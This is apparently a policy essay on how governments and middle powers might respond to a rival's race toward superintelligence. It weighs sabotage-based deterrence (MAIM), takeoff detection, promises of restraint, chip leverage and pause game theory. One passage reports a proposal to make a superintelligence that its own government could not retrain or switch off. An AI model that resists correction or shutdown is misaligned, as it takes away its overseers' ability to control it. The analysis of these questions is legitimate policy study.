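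AI could help officials by summarizing intelligence, drafting laws or checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that cause misjudgments in a crisis. They also warn that officials may rely on it too much, that adversaries can manipulate today's models, and that a flood of AI-generated data could make mistakes more likely under time pressure. Middle powers might also have the problem of asking a model from the leading country how to respond to that country's lead.

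These measures all move power from legislatures to ministers, agencies or software. Enow thinks democracies can become faster without giving up their checks, and points out that slow debate often exposes risks that rushed governments miss. China's Covid-tracking apps, for example, wrongly confined many people, who had no effective way to challenge the result. This is a good reason to keep appeals and audits, but it does not show that a legislature could keep control if it had to delegate a new power every few weeks.

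### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The best-known proposal for gaining time is *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, because no state could trust a rival with such power. They want to make the threat of sabotage a stable deterrent, so that no state tries to gain dominance through AI.

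The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state threatens to attack first rather than to retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state could begin by hacking the computers that train a model. If that failed, it could secretly damage data centres, then strike them with missiles, and finally explode a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent.

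Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. In his example, the United States leads and China is the saboteur, but he says the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
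| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. The probabilities are one researcher's judgment. He notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate strongly, so the second claim depends partly on the third.

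Even if sabotage added six months to a 16-month window, a government that takes two years to respond would still be two months late. A longer delay would help more, but the attacks most likely to cause one are also the most likely to start a war.

Critics doubt that states could carry out the threat. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to put underground, on companies with lax security, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. They disagree partly about what sabotage has to achieve. Ruining one training run is much easier than destroying a country's whole AI industry, but gains less time.

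A credible threat might also fail to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from RAND researchers, including Mazarr, that giving up a program leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack, so it might as well keep going. They answer that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. Mazarr adds that a state could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first. Each side would therefore have a reason to hurry and would watch the other for signs of danger with what he and his colleagues call "an intensity verging on paranoia".

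The risk of escalation is the most serious objection. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows what states' red lines on AI are, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that a state unable to do enough damage by hacking or sabotage might see few ways to survive other than escalation. It also expects any such system to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

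Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that agreed escalation steps, regular talks and inspections would make the race safer. They do not think red lines have to be exact, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the American threat to retaliate is vague. They are probably right that governments would fear a rival's AI even without MAIM. But a government that has prepared attacks and announced when it might use them can act on a false alarm much faster than one that has not.

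MAIM is also hard to reconcile with democratic control. Hackers need months inside a network before they can damage it reliably, so a legislature would have to authorize secret preparations in peacetime, and few of its members could review them. A threat from Germany or Japan would hardly be credible against either leading country, and if the leader were the United States, they would be threatening the ally that defends them.

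### Would rivals notice in time?

Sabotage can gain time only if the follower sees the danger early enough to act. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a key assumption is that there is some level of progress that rivals can both detect and stop before it leads to smarter-than-human AI.

Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice a takeoff that lasted months to years. A much faster takeoff might take China by surprise, while a much slower one might not give the United States a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence also takes months to years, although MIRI's David Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks. According to AI Frontiers, spies probably could not keep up with a sudden breakthrough, especially if many laboratories shared the work and the leader spread false information to look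 less advanced.

How much time rivals have to respond may depend on how the leading state uses its AI. In the interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy distinguished between software that analyzes intelligence a state already collects, which rivals might never see, and an industrial build-up, such as filling the ocean with sensors, which they would see. The build-up would give them more time.

Governments may see the evidence and still not believe it. Rendall and colleagues argue that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Delaney mentions that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security agencies already routinely spy on rival AI programs, and that many analysts understand the stakes. But analysts can explain away good evidence,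 as the CIA's did before the first Soviet atomic test, and those who understand a warning still have to persuade a president.

Rendall and colleagues see one benefit in disbelief, since leaders who do not fear a rival's AI have no reason to start a preventive war over it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, it can keep the project secret, or its rivals think they can win.

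But the follower's ignorance also leaves it open to domination. Suppose a lead becomes decisive after 18 months. The follower could offset the lead with its own 12-month program, or delay it with an attack that takes two months to prepare.

| When the follower recognizes the shift | Own program ready in time? | Attack possible in time? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| By month 6 | Yes | Yes | A costly response to a false alarm |
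| Months 7 to 16 | No | Yes | Preventive war |
| After month 16 | No | No | Domination |

In this example, the risk of war is highest if the follower recognizes midway through that it is losing, when only an attack could still change that. After month 16, the risk of preventive war disappears because the follower has lost its chance to fight one. Earlier monitoring is therefore safest if it moves recognition into the first six months. Moving recognition only from month 17 to month 12 gives the follower a chance to save itself but also makes war more likely.

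Nuclear weapons would make the follower less desperate, but only if it trusted them to survive against a superintelligent opponent.

### Promises of restraint

The leading country could reduce the danger of war by convincing others that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. Complete reassurance is very hard, but they think partial reassurance might be enough because a rival would be uncertain about several things.

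Suppose China thought there was a 40 percent chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then threaten China's survival. The combined risk would be 10 percent. If American promises reduced the chance of such a threat to 20 percent, the combined risk would fall to 4 percent, which might be too low for China to risk a nuclear war over.

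The commitment problem makes such promises hard to believe. Patell and Guest divide it into two parts. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might not restrain it once AI had made the country much richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that American intentions could change. An honest president cannot guarantee what the next one will do, and might also be tempted to break the promise once dominance came within reach.

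A public promise would be weak on its own because the usual penalty for breaking one is a loss of reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. Patell and Guest also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, and taking measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible. They call the stronger measures speculative, partly because some depend on technology that does not exist.

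Mazarr proposes a strategy of restraint and resilience that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, watch each other closely, and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Most importantly, they would protect power grids, networks and data centres well enough that no sudden attack could succeed. The strategy suits his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps. If it arrived suddenly instead, the country that was behind would have promised not to attack, which would be the only response it could still make quickly.

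Resilience lengthens the response window, because a leader needs a larger advantage to dominate a well-protected country. The gain may be small if the lead is growing quickly, since doubling the lead needed for dominance adds only the time the lead takes to double. Unlike sabotage, though, better defences would also help against criminals and would do little harm if the alarm proved false.

### What middle powers could withhold

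The leader in AI needs supplies from middle powers, such as Taiwanese and South Korean chips and Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. A post from Forethought proposes that middle powers use these supplies to bargain with the United States while it still needs their help against China. In return, they would demand the same access to frontier models as American companies have, and comparable access for their armed forces.

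The post suggests several ways to strengthen this position:

- Allies could host secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access.
- They could buy large stakes in those companies, or use so much of their AI that cutting them off would be expensive.
- They could build a relationship with China that would let them sell chips there if Washington refused.
- Much later, they could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the bargain.

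The last two would be hard for allies to propose. The threat to turn to China is central to the plan but, by the post's own account, far outside normal politics. A democracy that made the threat might lose American military protection before it gained any Chinese technology, and would have to trust an authoritarian government to keep up the supply. The more modest measures look more practical, but access also creates dependence, as the June 2026 suspension showed.

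Withholding chips would work slowly against a leader that already had many, because its existing data centres would keep running. In a software intelligence explosion, those data centres might be all it needed. The threat of withholding chips is stronger against a leader that must build more hardware to keep its lead. In RAND's model of denial, slowing the leader rarely worked once an intelligence explosion was under way.

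The second stage of the Forethought plan is to make sure any American superintelligence would refuse to help crush other countries. For this commitment to be binding, the United States must be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or build another without the same limits. The post acknowledges that this would mean permanently handing political and military power to AI, which Americans might think insane. It also says middle powers should begin pressing the United States for such limits now, because their leverage will shrink as its lead grows.

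### Agreed limits and moratoriums

A moratorium on AI development would give governments more time to respond by stopping the progress of whoever is ahead, and in principle it could last as long as a slow government needed. The usual objection is that each country would do better by continuing while the others stopped.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to test that objection. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk that superintelligence escapes control, which harms both. The result depends on the gap between the states' capabilities, the value of winning ($W$), the harm from losing control ($C$), and how uncertain the states are about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1 - W$.

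A stripped-down case shows how this works. Suppose that the states are equal, that the winner takes everything ($W = 1$), and that a state racing against a paused rival always wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause, it expects $0.85 - 0.15C$. Keeping the pause is therefore better when

$$0.5 > 0.85 - 0.15C,$$

which means $C$ must be above about 2.3. Losing control has to seem more than twice as bad as winning seems good. If the loser keeps some benefits, so that $W = 0.7$, the pause is worth 0.65 and the threshold falls to about 1.3.

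In this simple case, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, even above the threshold, so the pause depends on trust. Katzke and Futerman call the whole problem a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they think others will.

Roussel and colleagues' full model has four "worlds". In the first, both states pause because they fear a catastrophe more than they want to win. In the second, both race. In the third, both would pause if each trusted the other. In the fourth, the leader pauses but the follower races to catch up. When the states are nearly level and their fear of catastrophe is modest, racing is the stable result. This is discouraging for two countries whose models are only months apart.

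Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned polling on the subject and campaigns for a ban, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. A poll of voters is also weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought its rival was about to win. The model does not include how each side would check that the other had stopped.

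Checking compliance is the main practical obstacle. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes that a developer can usually escape a national ban by moving abroad, so limits have to be international, with clear definitions and practical enforcement. Enforcement would rely on the enormous amounts of computing that powerful AI now requires. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and that this kind of clear distinction helped earlier arms agreements succeed. Their view seems optimistic, since the same data centre can serve customers and automate AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with the United States and China, which could then recruit or pressure other countries.

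### Which proposals need years of preparation

Some of these proposals have long lags of their own.

| Proposal | What could start within weeks | What would probably take years |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Tests of models that companies share | Expert staff and reliable intelligence on a closed rival |
| Triggers and delegated powers | An emergency law, if parties agree | Tested measurements and wide support for the limits on those powers |
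| Faster deployment | Use of released models on existing systems | New networks, trained staff and military doctrine |
| Sabotage as deterrence | Some cyberattacks | Shared red lines and inspections that make it stable |
| Promises of restraint | A public declaration | Technical limits that a later government could not remove |
| Resilience | Software repairs | Stronger power grids, networks and encryption |
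| Middle-power leverage | Restrictions on chip equipment | New data centres and a joint policy among allies |
| Moratorium | A pause announced by both leaders | Verification that each side trusts |

The second column is a rough judgment, but it separates measures that use existing tools from those that need new institutions. A government cannot wait for clear evidence of a decisive lead before it starts building those institutions. It would have to pay for them while many voters and officials still thought the danger was imaginary, and democracies have usually been slowest to act in that situation.

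The quicker measures also depend on the slower ones. A trigger is unreliable without good tests, and an announced pause may collapse within weeks if neither side can check the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that some developments in AI would make robust monitoring impossible. If better algorithms let a developer build dangerous systems with few chips, inspectors could no longer find those systems by counting data centres. Governments could then lose the chance to agree on limits even before anyone had a decisive lead.
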